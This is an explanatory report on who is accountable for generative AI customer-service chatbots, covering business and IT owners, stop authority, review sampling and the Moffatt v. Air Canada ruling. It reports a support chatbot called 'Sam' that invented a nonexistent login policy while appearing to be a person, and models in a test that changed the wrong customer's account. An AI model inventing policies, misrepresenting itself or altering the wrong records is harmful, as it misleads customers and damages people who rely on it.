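# Who is accountable for a generative AI customer-service chatbot: dividing responsibility between business and IT owners

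## What a customer-service chatbot consists of and who can be accountable for it

A generative AI customer-service chatbot is a program on a company's website or app that answers customers' questions by generating new text. Older chatbots matched a question to a menu and returned a reply that someone at the company had written in advance. A generative chatbot sends the question to a large language model, a statistical system trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and shows the customer the model's output. Companies use these chatbots to explain their rules, look up orders and sometimes change bookings or pay refunds.

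Usually nobody at the company reads a chatbot's reply before the customer does, so the company needs people who answer for the replies, check them and can stop them. Companies commonly divide this responsibility between two managers. The business owner runs the function that the chatbot serves, usually customer service, and answers within the company for the chatbot's purpose, content and results. The IT owner answers for its hosting, connections, access rights, security and availability. Often an outside supplier also provides the model, the chatbot software or its day-to-day operation. A wrong reply can originate with any of these three.

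### One question, part by part

Suppose a customer of an online shop types that a kettle arrived broken five weeks ago and asks for the money back.

Customers type their questions into a chat window on the website, which the company uses to shape what they will rely on. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists some of the design choices: whether the chatbot sits behind a login, how much company branding surrounds it, which subjects it invites, and when it sends a question to a person. IT staff or the supplier usually change the window's code, while the business owner decides its wording. A careless redesign can hide the button for reaching a human or leave customers unaware that they are writing to software.

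Before a customer's question reaches the model, the software adds a block of standing instructions called the system prompt. It is written in ordinary sentences, so changing it takes no programming. *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025) gives the example of a rule never to agree to discuss prices. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot developed at the bank NatWest to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. Its prompts contain the bank's internal policies, the chatbot's role, the order of its questions and a list of prohibitions. The business owner's staff should control this text, but in practice whoever has the login to the configuration screen can change it, and that may be IT or the supplier. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026)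 reports that prompt edits there go live as configuration, without a new release of code. Such edits often "function like policy changes", since they can alter the brand's tone or the point at which a chat goes to staff. In the kettle case, a new instruction to keep answers short could be enough to make the chatbot leave out the exception for damaged goods.

Next, the software searches the knowledge base, the company documents from which the chatbot retrieves text, and places the best-matching passages beside the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Business staff normally write and retire the documents, and IT or the supplier runs the search index. An answer can be wrong because an editor left last year's returns page in place or because the search ranked the wrong page first. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the search side for a customer-service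 chatbot in live use. For 309 past questions, the search put the right help entry among its top 50 results 96.8% of the time, but after a further ranking step that entry came first only 56.3% of the time. The language model then chose among the ranked entries and picked correctly in about 81% of cases. Swapping in a different model moved that figure by less than one percentage point, so buying a bigger model would probably have corrected few of the remaining errors.

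The model usually belongs to the supplier. The company chooses it and adjusts a few settings, but can see or change little inside it. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cloud providers may release a new version under the same model name without notice, so the chatbot's replies can change even though the company has changed nothing. Some firms avoid this by running their own model. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained one for the customer support of a referral programme, partly to avoid depending on an outside service. The model then belongs to the firm's own technical staff, who must also maintain it.

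Output filters then check the draft reply. A filter may look for forbidden patterns of words, or it may be a second language model with a short list of things to reject. The business owner should decide what it blocks, and IT or the supplier sets it up. Filters miss some violations and block some acceptable replies. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a test of pattern-based filters for an email-handling tool on 29 draft messages. Its published rates work out to 11 of 16 violations caught and 4 of 13 acceptable drafts blocked. The drafts were deliberately tricky, so these rates don't predict error rates in ordinary traffic, but they do show why tightening a filter can block more acceptable replies. For example, a shop that blocks every sentence promising a refund will also block the correct ones.

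Some chatbots can also look up or change records, using small programs called tools. The IT owner controls what the tools can reach, and the business owner decides which actions the chatbot may take and up to what amount. All seven tools in the system of Stoianov and colleagues are read-only, so a bad output can misinform a customer but cannot move money. If tools can change records, a design fault can lead the chatbot to make a wrong change. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a simulated customer-service test with a second, "twin" customer added to the records. The lookup tool returned only one record, and two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, changed the wrong customer's account. In another part of the study, where the lookup offered a second page of results, both models fetched it every time. The danger came from the lookup tool, and using a better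 model did not remove it.

The last part is the handover to staff. The business owner sets the conditions for it and provides the staff, and IT or the supplier builds the connection. Wu and colleagues leave the final decision on handover to fixed program code, which also limits how many clarifying questions the chatbot can ask. Atreya and colleagues use a separate component that looks for signs of vulnerability and directs the customer to a specialist phone line. If the threshold for handover is too high, customers get stuck with the chatbot, but the usual performance figure, the share of conversations closed without a human, may improve. In a randomised trial by Stoianov and colleagues, that share was 63.3% with the old chatbot and 80.8% with the new one. They caution that a closed conversation is not necessarily a solved problem, so they also tracked how many customers came back within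 48 hours (34.1% with the old chatbot and 28.9% with the new one).

### How a chatbot produces a policy that no document contains

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out whenever they switched devices. Those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the policy did not exist and that "Sam" was a chatbot. A co-founder apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug.

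A language model builds a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than finding a rule and copying it out. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a continuation of the text so far. After a sentence telling the customer that the logouts are expected, a mention of a new policy is a fluent continuation whether or not the policy exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training makes this worse. They argue that models, like students in a hard exam, score higher by guessing because the usual tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and that developers optimise models to score well.

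Retrieval helps with this, but passages can be on topic and still lack the necessary fact, or two documents can conflict. A survey of retrieval systems, *SoK* (2026), cites legal research tools that gave false answers up to 33% of the time despite using retrieval. When Stoianov and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 their entire knowledge base at once, the share of answers flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules fell only from 17.5% to 17.1%. These were harder cases, which the older chatbot had failed to handle alone. *Learning on the Job* (July 2026) reports that the best published systems completed about 25% of tasks in a banking-support test with roughly 700 policy documents, and about 40% when given the necessary documents directly. Newer models may well do better.

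LinkedIn's figures are much lower. In a test on 100 past support interactions, Wang and colleagues found unsupported claims in 4.8% to 6.2% of answers from simpler retrieval set-ups and in under 0.1% of answers from their full system, which tightly restricts answering from anything but the retrieved articles. LinkedIn ran this test itself, with another language model as judge, and the definitions differ too much for a direct comparison with the 17% above. Still, the spread between set-ups suggests that how often a chatbot makes unsupported claims depends a good deal on how the company builds and instructs it, and a manager can answer for those choices.

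Gaps in the documents are also part of the problem. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in replies that human staff had written to customers, and could fully verify only about three quarters of them from the knowledge base and the records available to the chatbot. The rest were not necessarily wrong, because staff had access to records that the chatbot did not and knew unwritten rules. An editor can fill some of these gaps by writing down the missing rules, but about half of the gaps involved missing or incomplete customer records, which developers would need to fix.

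Customers often cannot tell from a chatbot's tone that its answer is wrong. In a test of language models on general questions, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. A reviewer who skims transcripts for hesitant replies will miss most of the wrong ones.

### Why the same question gets different answers

The software converts a model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how a different early word can lead to a different sentence and, in a chatbot with tools, to a different action. Given the same message about a refund, one run may ask a clarifying question, another may check the account, and a third may recommend passing the case to staff. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to a word that leads to the correct refund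 rule and 10% to a word that leads to a wrong one. A tester who asks once will probably see the correct rule, but about a hundred of every thousand customers will see the wrong one.

Engineers can lower a setting called temperature to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token, but replies still vary. The supplier's servers process many users' requests together, and *Stochastic CHAOS* explains how this grouping introduces tiny numerical differences that can change the reply. It cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test questions differed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Replies can also differ because an editor has updated an article or the order database has changed in the meantime.

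A reviewer therefore proves very little by typing a complaint back into the chat window and getting a correct answer. The reviewer needs a record of what the software retrieved and generated at the time. Wu and colleagues' system logs this for every request, including the search scores, the rules that applied and the final choice.

### Three meanings of "accountable"

People use the word for three different things, and arguments about chatbots often slide between them.

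Legal liability is the duty of an organisation or person to compensate others or face a penalty under the law. An AI system cannot be liable because it has no legal personality, as Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) points out, so the question is which of the businesses and people involved with it must pay. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong account of a refund rule. A company cannot avoid liability just by arguing that it never authorised the chatbot to promise anything, because a customer may still have reasonably relied on what the company's own channel told them, as Mondaq notes. A contract with the supplier may let the company recover some of the money afterwards.

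Internal accountability is the duty of a named person to explain a result and answer for it inside the organisation. Operational responsibility is the duty to do the work, such as editing the articles, reading the transcripts and renewing the access keys.

Suppose the chatbot rejects a customer's claim for a damaged kettle because the returns page never mentioned damaged goods. The shop is liable, if anyone is. The head of customer service, as business owner, has to explain to the directors why the page stayed wrong for so long. A content editor has to correct the page, and a technician at the supplier has to reload the index. An organisation can pass all of the operational work to a supplier, but it still needs someone of its own to explain what went wrong. Reassigning responsibility within the organisation doesn't affect the customer's claim, but it may well determine whether anyone checks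 the returns page.

### Authority, means and knowledge

Stopping a chatbot requires the authority to stop it, which is the recognised right to order it switched off or restricted. It also requires the means to stop it, which are the technical access and tested procedure for carrying out that order. To decide whether to give the order, somebody must know what answers customers are getting, whether those answers are wrong, and roughly how many people are affected.

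For example, an engineer on call on a Saturday night has the administrator's password and could take the chatbot down in a minute, but nobody has told her that she may. When a customer's angry screenshot reaches her, she can't tell whether the chatbot has misstated the refund rule or the customer just dislikes it. The head of customer service has the authority to take the chatbot down and would recognise the error immediately, but is away and has no password.

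Even a company with ample technical skill may not know that a change has harmed its product. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added one line to the system prompt of its coding product to shorten the replies. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop in quality on one measure, and the company removed the line four days after releasing it. Two other faults had appeared in the preceding weeks, and early complaints about quality were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic had full authority over the product and could undo the change at once, but it took time to discover that something was wrong and which change had caused it. A retailer that changes one line of its customer-service chatbot's prompt faces the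 same difficulty, probably with fewer tests.

### Degrees of stopping

Switching off is the bluntest of several options.

| Degree | What customers still get | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a topic | Answers on every other subject | A filter or instruction that recognises the topic reliably |
| Removing an action, such as refunds | Information, but no transactions | Access rights that IT can withdraw for one tool alone |
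| Returning to an earlier version | The chatbot as it was before the fault | Saved versions of the prompt, documents and settings |
| Sending all chats to staff | A person in the same chat window | Enough trained staff on duty |
| Switching off | A notice, a phone number or an email address | Access to the website or the hosting, at any hour |

The milder steps need more preparation and a better diagnosis. Blocking refund questions will not fix a fault in the search index that affects every subject. LinkedIn had such a fault, a contaminated index that would have taken hours to rebuild. Wang and colleagues report that engineers could use a route built in advance to redirect searches to a pool of content known to be safe, which cut the recovery from hours to minutes. A company returning to an earlier version can restore only what it has saved. If the supplier has replaced the model, the old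 prompt will run on the new model.

Sending all chats to staff depends more on the business owner than on any technology. In the trial by Stoianov and colleagues, the chatbot closed 80.8% of conversations without a human. At that rate, staff see about one conversation in five, and sending them every chat would increase their volume roughly fivefold within the hour.

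## How organisations divide duties between a business owner and an IT owner

Companies that split responsibility for a chatbot usually have the business owner make the decisions, while the IT owner is responsible for the technology. As business owner, the head of customer service approves the chatbot's release to customers, accepts the risk that some answers will be wrong, reviews conversations on a schedule and can order a shutdown.

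Organisations divided duties between business and IT owners before chatbots existed. Researchers at MIT CISR, a centre that studies how companies organise their technology, published a book in 2004 on who should make which decisions about IT. The centre now finds that AI is making the division between IT and the business units less clear. For example, a line in a chatbot's system prompt such as "Refuse returns after 30 days" is both a customer-service rule and a piece of configuration.

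### Ten duties

Because of this overlap, a company has to assign each duty separately. The table shows one workable division. If a company buys its chatbot as a service, the supplier does much of the work listed in the third column.

| Duty | Who decides | Who does the work | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text in the knowledge base | Business owner | Content editors write it; IT reloads the search index | Customer-service staff, IT owner |
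| System prompt | Business owner | Business staff draft it; IT tests it, publishes it and saves the old version | Customer-service staff, on-call engineer |
| Model version | IT owner, but the business owner can refuse it | IT installs it; business staff check sample answers | Reviewers of chats |
| Access rights | IT owner, within limits on refunds and other actions that the business owner sets | System administrators | Business owner, security team |
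| Logs | IT owner, after agreeing their contents with the business owner | IT | Reviewers, privacy staff |
| Sampling of chats | Business owner | Trained customer-service staff | IT owner, if an error looks technical |
| Complaints | Business owner | Customer-service staff | IT owner, on the same day if several concern one subject |
| Release approval | Business owner, once the IT owner confirms the technical checks | IT | Customer-service staff, on-call engineer |
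| Stop order | Business owner at any time; on-call engineer when an agreed trigger occurs | On-call engineer | Both owners, staff on duty, customers |
| Restart | Business owner, once the IT owner confirms the repair | IT | Staff on duty, whoever reported the fault |

The model version is the hardest of these to assign. The IT owner usually hears first that the supplier is retiring an old model and can test whether the new one runs, but needs the business owner to judge whether it explains the returns rule properly. The business owner may have little power to refuse the new model, because the old one will disappear anyway. The practical options may be to accept the new model, restrict the subjects it answers on, or change supplier. Any of these takes time, so the business owner needs to hear about the retirement weeks ahead.

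The business owner needs a say in what the chatbot logs, because complaint investigations depend on those records. An engineer choosing alone may record only the response times and crashes that engineers need. If the business owner doesn't ask before launch for the logs to include the retrieved passages, the prompt in force and the reply, nobody can recover them afterwards.

The table allows two people to stop the chatbot, but only the business owner decides when its answers are good enough to restart it. The rules differ because an engineer who stops a sound chatbot makes customers wait longer and gives staff more chats to answer, while one who restarts a faulty chatbot exposes customers to wrong answers again, which the company may have to honour.

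### What published schemes assign to the owner

The full division, in which the business owner reviews the chatbot and orders its shutdown while IT only runs the infrastructure, seems to exist more as general advice than as any one organisation's published policy. The closest match in wording is Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), which is optional advice for New South Wales government agencies. It recommends one accountable owner for each AI agent, meaning an AI system that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. This is a "business owner" if the agent automates business or customer-facing processes and an "IT owner" if it automates systems or infrastructure. A returns chatbot would have a business owner, and the guidance does not divide the chatbot's duties between that person and an IT owner.

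Australian federal agencies may split accountability for an AI use between their business and technology areas. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) applies, with some exceptions, to departments and other bodies that are legally part of the federal government. The accompanying *Standard for accountability* requires an "accountable use case owner" for each AI use within the policy's scope. The owner must carry out an impact assessment, monitor and evaluate the use regularly, and repeat the assessment when necessary, but can delegate these actions to other suitable staff. The standard recommends involving the technology area and considering shared accountability.

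The Digital Transformation Agency says each of its IT systems has a system owner and each AI use has an executive sponsor. It makes the two jointly responsible for safe implementation and for monitoring. This resembles the division between business and IT owners, except that both people are responsible for monitoring. The Australian Capital Territory (ACT) Government's *Draft ACT AI Policy and Assurance Framework* calls for four responsible officers per eligible project, including an "AI system owner", and recommends a different person for each role.

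Naming more people on a form does not necessarily lead to more checking. The federal register must include each system's description, risk rating, and owner's name and email address, but the dates of the last and next reviews are required only for high-risk uses. An ordinary customer-service chatbot could therefore be listed with an owner but no review date, even though the owner has a duty to monitor it. Adding the date would take almost no effort and would let someone else notice a missed review.

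Nobody can yet say how well the federal scheme works. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* gives agencies 12 months from the policy's start in December 2025 to name their use case owners, and most of the new requirements begin in December 2026 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). Evidence from New South Wales suggests that practice can fall well short of guidance. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reported that a 2026 audit of technology governance at ten agencies with more significant AI use found that only half had their own AI policy. In August 2026, *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) reported that the state had introduced mandatory rules requiring each agency to appoint an accountable official.

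In Australia the accountable owner must ensure that monitoring happens, whereas an example in Singapore's framework assigns it to the product teams that build the agent. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) dates the framework's launch to 22 January 2026 and describes it as the first governance framework specifically for AI agents. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a revised version in May. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates how an organisation might divide duties among four groups. Senior decision-makers, including department leaders, define the permitted uses and the process for escalating problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, cybersecurity teams protect it, and users follow the rules and report faults.

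The chatbot's builders can readily notice failed searches and sudden changes in traffic, but they are less likely to know that the returns period changed last week. A company that follows the Singaporean illustration would therefore need to put customer-service staff in the product team or regularly send those staff a sample of chats.

The same document describes how PwC Singapore divides duties for a tool that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner remains accountable for responsible use of the tool and for human oversight, and confirms that the tool serves a proper purpose. PwC's AI Factory, an in-house development team, writes the prompts, selects the model and manages updates. A separate technology risk team advises on controls, and staff check and approve each draft they use. This looks much like the business and IT split, with prompts on the technical side. But at PwC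 a professional reads every draft before it is used, whereas no one reads a customer-service chatbot's answers before customers see them, so the company has to compensate by testing the chatbot before release and sampling its answers afterwards.

### Who may change the chatbot, and who may stop it

*Enterprise AI Ownership Framework*, an article on the blog of the consulting and IT company Infosys, offers the most detailed set of decision rights. It describes nine roles, including a business owner who answers for results, a product owner who runs one AI service, a platform owner who runs the shared technology, and an operations team on call. The business owner has the final say on launch, after the platform, model and risk staff have signed off, and is the only one who can accept a known risk. Minor changes to a prompt, model or tool go to the product owner, while major ones go to the platform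 owner and the model owner, who is responsible for the model's quality.

Dividing changes into minor and major will cause trouble for a chatbot unless somebody defines the categories by their effect on customers. Replacing the model is a major change in engineering terms, while an instruction to keep answers short looks minor but could cost a customer a refund. An approval rule based on technical size would send the new model to several experts and let the instruction through with one signature. A better test is whether the change could alter a price, deadline, right or condition that the chatbot explains.

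Infosys gives the "Ops/Platform Owner" authority to stop the system "in the moment" and makes the business owner the point of escalation, who decides what happens next. In a heavily regulated business, the legal or compliance team may also have the right to stop it. *Assigning Accountability for Enterprise AI Before Something Goes Wrong* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes the same scheme but gives the authority mainly to the platform owner. The original is less definite, because operations and platform are separate roles among its nine. Each may wait for the other to act, so a company that adopts the scheme needs to write down which job holds the authority on each shift.

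Under the scheme, the business owner also classifies how severe an incident is for the business. If the engineer's right to stop the chatbot depends on that classification, the engineer still has to wait for the business owner. To avoid this, the engineer could stop the chatbot when a fixed condition occurs, and the business owner could judge the severity later. Infosys supports its scheme with imagined scenarios and gives no data on organisations that have tried it.

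NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the US standards agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, is more general. An organisation that follows it documents roles and lines of communication, decides how often to review its risk management, and has its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It also assigns the responsibility to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and makes sure that people understand the assignment. The framework is meant for organisations of every kind and does not name the job that should carry this responsibility, so a company still has to decide that itself. NIST is revising the framework and will update its companion book of suggestions afterwards.

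In a separate profile for generative AI, NIST suggests setting specific criteria for deactivating a system and reviewing them regularly. When an incident meets the criteria, staff escalate it to the organisation's "risk management authority", which need not be either of the two owners. NIST also recommends a communication plan that covers the reasons for the shutdown, the alternatives and whom to contact. For a shop, this would include a notice to customers in the chat window and a message to the staff who will take over their questions.

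Australia's standard does not assign anyone the authority to stop a system. The use case owner's duties to monitor and manage risk may imply that authority, particularly if the agency gives the role to a senior manager. But the uncertainty could delay a shutdown, because an engineer asked to switch off the chatbot might not know whether the request is an order.

Singapore's IMDA recommends in its framework that an agent's actions be denied by default when the approval process fails, for example because the human supervisors are unreachable. A shop could apply this rule to refunds, so that the chatbot cannot issue one if no supervisor responds. The rule works for refunds because software can block them until someone approves. It does not prevent the chatbot from telling a customer the wrong returns period, because nobody approves its answers before they are sent. To deal with wrong answers,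 the company needs a person with authority to stop the chatbot, or a rule that restricts it automatically.

### The case for each kind of owner

The main argument for business ownership is that the head of customer service understands the chatbot's answers and is affected by them. This manager benefits when the chatbot saves staff time but also has to deal with the customers it misleads, and so has reason to weigh the benefits and harms properly. Infosys gives the example of a claims system that wrongly denies or delays valid claims, and holds the business owner accountable for the harm, rather than the data scientist.

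A chatbot's savings appear in this quarter's budget, while its wrong answers may surface as complaints months later, or never, if customers give up. Wondrasek, writing on a software company's blog, argues that the right to stop a system is useless if the person who holds it gains from keeping the system running. That overstates the conflict, since a manager who benefits from the chatbot would also suffer from a public failure, but it is still a good reason to give a second person the right to stop it.

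IT ownership has practical advantages. IT staff may already be on call at night, they hold administrator access, and they can apply the same security rules to every chatbot in the company. In a small company there may be no alternative. Zander Deitz of Productiv, which sells software for managing AI subscriptions, says in IT Brew's *Who really controls AI in an organization?* that responsibility in a startup typically falls on the chief information officer or the chief information security officer. But IT cannot accept a risk it doesn't understand. An engineer may see the chatbot answering quickly, with no errors in the log, while it gives every customer the wrong deadline. IT managers can also have a conflict of interest if their targets include availability, because every shutdown counts against them.

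Christian Petersen, chief technology officer of Neuralogics Group, argues in the same article that every AI system needs both a business owner and a technology owner. He says the business side should document what the AI is for and what it should not do, and the technology side should document which tools can reach which data. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, include both owners in their minimum set of controls for AI agents in smaller companies, along with a kill switch and a process for changing prompts and models. They also propose a one-page charter for each agent that records its owner, forbidden actions and shutdown procedure. They acknowledge that their framework, presented in a position paper, still needs testing in real companies.

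Joint ownership suits chatbots because an outdated page and a badly ranked search result can produce the same wrong answer, and it may take both owners to find out which one caused it. But each owner can assume that the other is watching. If both are accountable for reading chats, for example, it is easy for each to put it off. A company can keep the benefit and avoid much of the problem by sharing ownership of the chatbot but making one person accountable for each duty.

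Central ownership gives the chatbot to one officer or committee that oversees AI across the company. According to IT Brew's *Who owns AI governance (and is it IT)?*, a 2025 survey by Amazon's cloud business found that 60% of organisations had already appointed a dedicated AI executive, who could take this role. In the same article, Nathan Olson of the accounting and advisory firm Baker Tilly gives ownership to a group that meets regularly to approve and review uses of AI. Rohan Sen of PwC wants a single person, perhaps the chief risk, compliance or privacy officer, to break ties after the others have given their views. That person does not depend on the chatbot's savings and can compare its error rate with those of the company's other systems.

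Infosys objects that a central team does not suffer the operational consequences of a bad system, usually cannot formally accept business risk, and becomes a bottleneck. The last objection is the most serious for a chatbot, because a committee that meets every fortnight cannot respond quickly to a fault. Wondrasek cites survey evidence that many companies cannot halt an AI system until their board or chief executive steps in. Central ownership seems better suited to slower work, such as setting common standards, settling disputes and checking that reviews take place.

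For most customer-service chatbots, these arguments favour one business owner who accepts the risk, an IT owner with a limited right to stop the chatbot, and a central officer who settles disagreements. Of these, companies are most likely to resist the right to stop the chatbot, because it lets an engineer withdraw a service that another department runs. The value of that right depends on how quickly faults do harm and how long it takes to reach the business owner.

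### A faulty update on a Friday evening

Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 4,000 chats a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and 5% of them, or 200, are about returns. At 18:00 on Friday, an update damages the returns information, and from then on 40% of answers about returns are wrong. That makes 80 wrong answers a day, or about 3.3 an hour. An engineer notices the problem at 20:00.

If only the business owner is allowed to stop the chatbot, and nobody reaches her until Monday at 09:00, the fault runs for 63 hours. At a rate of 80 wrong answers every 24 hours, that produces 210 wrong answers. If the engineer is allowed to suspend the chatbot on an agreed trigger and does so within 15 minutes, the fault runs for two and a quarter hours and produces about 8.

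| Arrangement | Duration of the fault | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the business owner may stop it; reached on Monday at 09:00 | 63 hours | 210 |
| Only the business owner may stop it; on call and reached by 22:00 | 4 hours | 13 |
| IT may stop it within 15 minutes of noticing at 20:00 | 2¼ hours | 8 |
| IT may stop it within 15 minutes, but notices on Saturday at 08:00 | 14¼ hours | 48 |

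Most of the improvement comes from having someone available who is allowed to act. A business owner who answers her phone on Friday evening does almost as well as the engineer. A company that dislikes giving IT the right to stop the chatbot could therefore set up a rota of customer-service managers instead. It would have to pay them to be on call, and they would still need an engineer to carry out the order. Once the engineer has authority, nearly all of the remaining harm happens before anyone knows about the fault, so much depends on noticing it early, as the last row shows.

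Switching off the whole chatbot from 20:15 on Friday until 09:00 on Monday would affect about 10,100 chats and prevent about 200 wrong answers. Blocking only the returns questions would prevent the same 200 while affecting about 500 chats. The engineer should therefore be authorised to block the topic first, and to shut down the whole chatbot only if the block fails or the fault affects other subjects. Even the topic block would deny about 300 customers a correct answer, which is a reason to have some staff on duty at the weekend.

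The engineer doesn't know the returns rules, so the business owner has to decide in advance what should trigger a block. For example, customer-service staff could write ten returns questions with their correct answers. Every two hours, software would put the questions to the chatbot and compare its replies with those answers, and the engineer would block returns questions if three or more replies were wrong. If the chatbot were getting 40% of returns answers wrong, each test would have about an 83% chance of finding at least three errors, and a fault missed at 20:00 would probably be detected at 22:00.

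The failure threshold determines how often the engineer interrupts a healthy service. If 1% of returns answers are wrong even in normal times, a threshold of three failures would produce a false alarm about once every two years. Lowering it to two would catch the Friday fault in 95% of tests, but false alarms would come about every three weeks. At that rate the business owner might well withdraw the engineer's authority. These figures assume that the ten answers are independent and that the software marks them correctly. One bad page can spoil several answers at once, so the shop would need to adjust the threshold from experience.

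### What a sample of fifty chats can find

Test questions catch only the faults someone thought to test for, so the business owner's staff also have to read real conversations. In the example, 80 of each day's 4,000 chats (2%) contain the error. A random sample of 50 chats therefore has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of including at least one with the error. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 150 chats.

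The chance of missing a fault matters less when reviews are daily. If a fault begins just after a monthly review, the chatbot gives about 2,400 wrong answers before the next one. That review has a 36% chance of missing the fault, and if it does, another 2,400 wrong answers follow. A reviewer who reads 50 chats every day has the same 36% chance of missing the fault on the first day, but only a 5% chance of missing it three days running, by which time the chatbot has given about 240 wrong answers. Reading 1,500 chats in one sitting at the end of the month would almost certainly reveal the fault, but up to a month late.

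Daily reading is thirty times as much work as a monthly sample of the same size. The shop can reduce this work by sampling chats by subject. Suppose its questions fall into ten subjects and the reviewer reads five chats from each. If 40% of answers about returns are wrong, the five returns chats have a 92% chance of containing at least one error. Reading ten returns chats after the update would raise the chance to 99.4%. This works only when a fault is concentrated in one subject. The reviewer will often know which subject to check, because the business owner approved the change to it.

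These percentages also assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong answer. If she recognises seven in ten, the chance of finding the fault in 50 random chats falls from 64% to 51%. A reviewer with the current returns policy open beside the transcript will recognise more wrong answers than one who only judges whether the reply sounds reasonable.

When a reviewer finds an error, they can pull ten more chats on the same subject from the past day to see whether it recurs. A shop that stopped its chatbot at the first error would stop it often, because even if only 1% of answers are wrong in an ordinary week, a random sample of 50 will contain at least one error about 39% of the time. The ten extra chats will probably all be correct if the first error was an isolated slip, but about four will be wrong if the returns information is damaged, and the business owner can then order the restriction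 that afternoon.

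## Air Canada and later rulings on who answers for a chatbot's words

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on who pays when a customer loses money by relying on a chatbot's wrong answer. It came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia. People often credit the ruling with settling more than it did.

### A refund rule that the airline's own page contradicted

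On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the airline's site, where the policy excluded requests made after the trip.

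Moffatt bought an outward ticket for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. An employee had said on the phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the call had covered claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and was still emailing the airline in February, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

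Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which a seller can commit by failing to take reasonable care to give customers accurate information. Claimants must prove five things, and Rivers found Moffatt had proved them all.

| What the claimant must prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| The company owed the customer a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
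| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's bereavement page |
| The company made it negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong |
| The customer lost money as a result | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

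The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that "in effect" it was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website. The "separate legal entity" phrase was Rivers's summary, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline. Employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work, so the airline's argument would probably have failed even if Moffatt had chatted with a person.

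Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement tickets would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest of C$36.14 and C$125 in tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The individual amounts listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.

### What the decision leaves open

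Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicted that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small claims court. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) notes that the decision does not bind courts in England and Wales, but expects an English court to approach a similar dispute similarly. In *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman described the decision as an incremental step, because the law already held people liable for their pre-programmed automated tools.

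Air Canada's chatbot may have been pre-programmed. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how it worked, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The answer about 90 days may have been a sentence that someone at the airline wrote in advance, or an old rule that nobody removed. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls the policy fabricated and presents the case as a ruling on AI hallucinations, but nothing in the decision shows that a language model invented the policy. The case is therefore poor evidence of how generative chatbots fail. Rivers's legal reasoning still applies to them, because he held that it makes no difference whether wrong information comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

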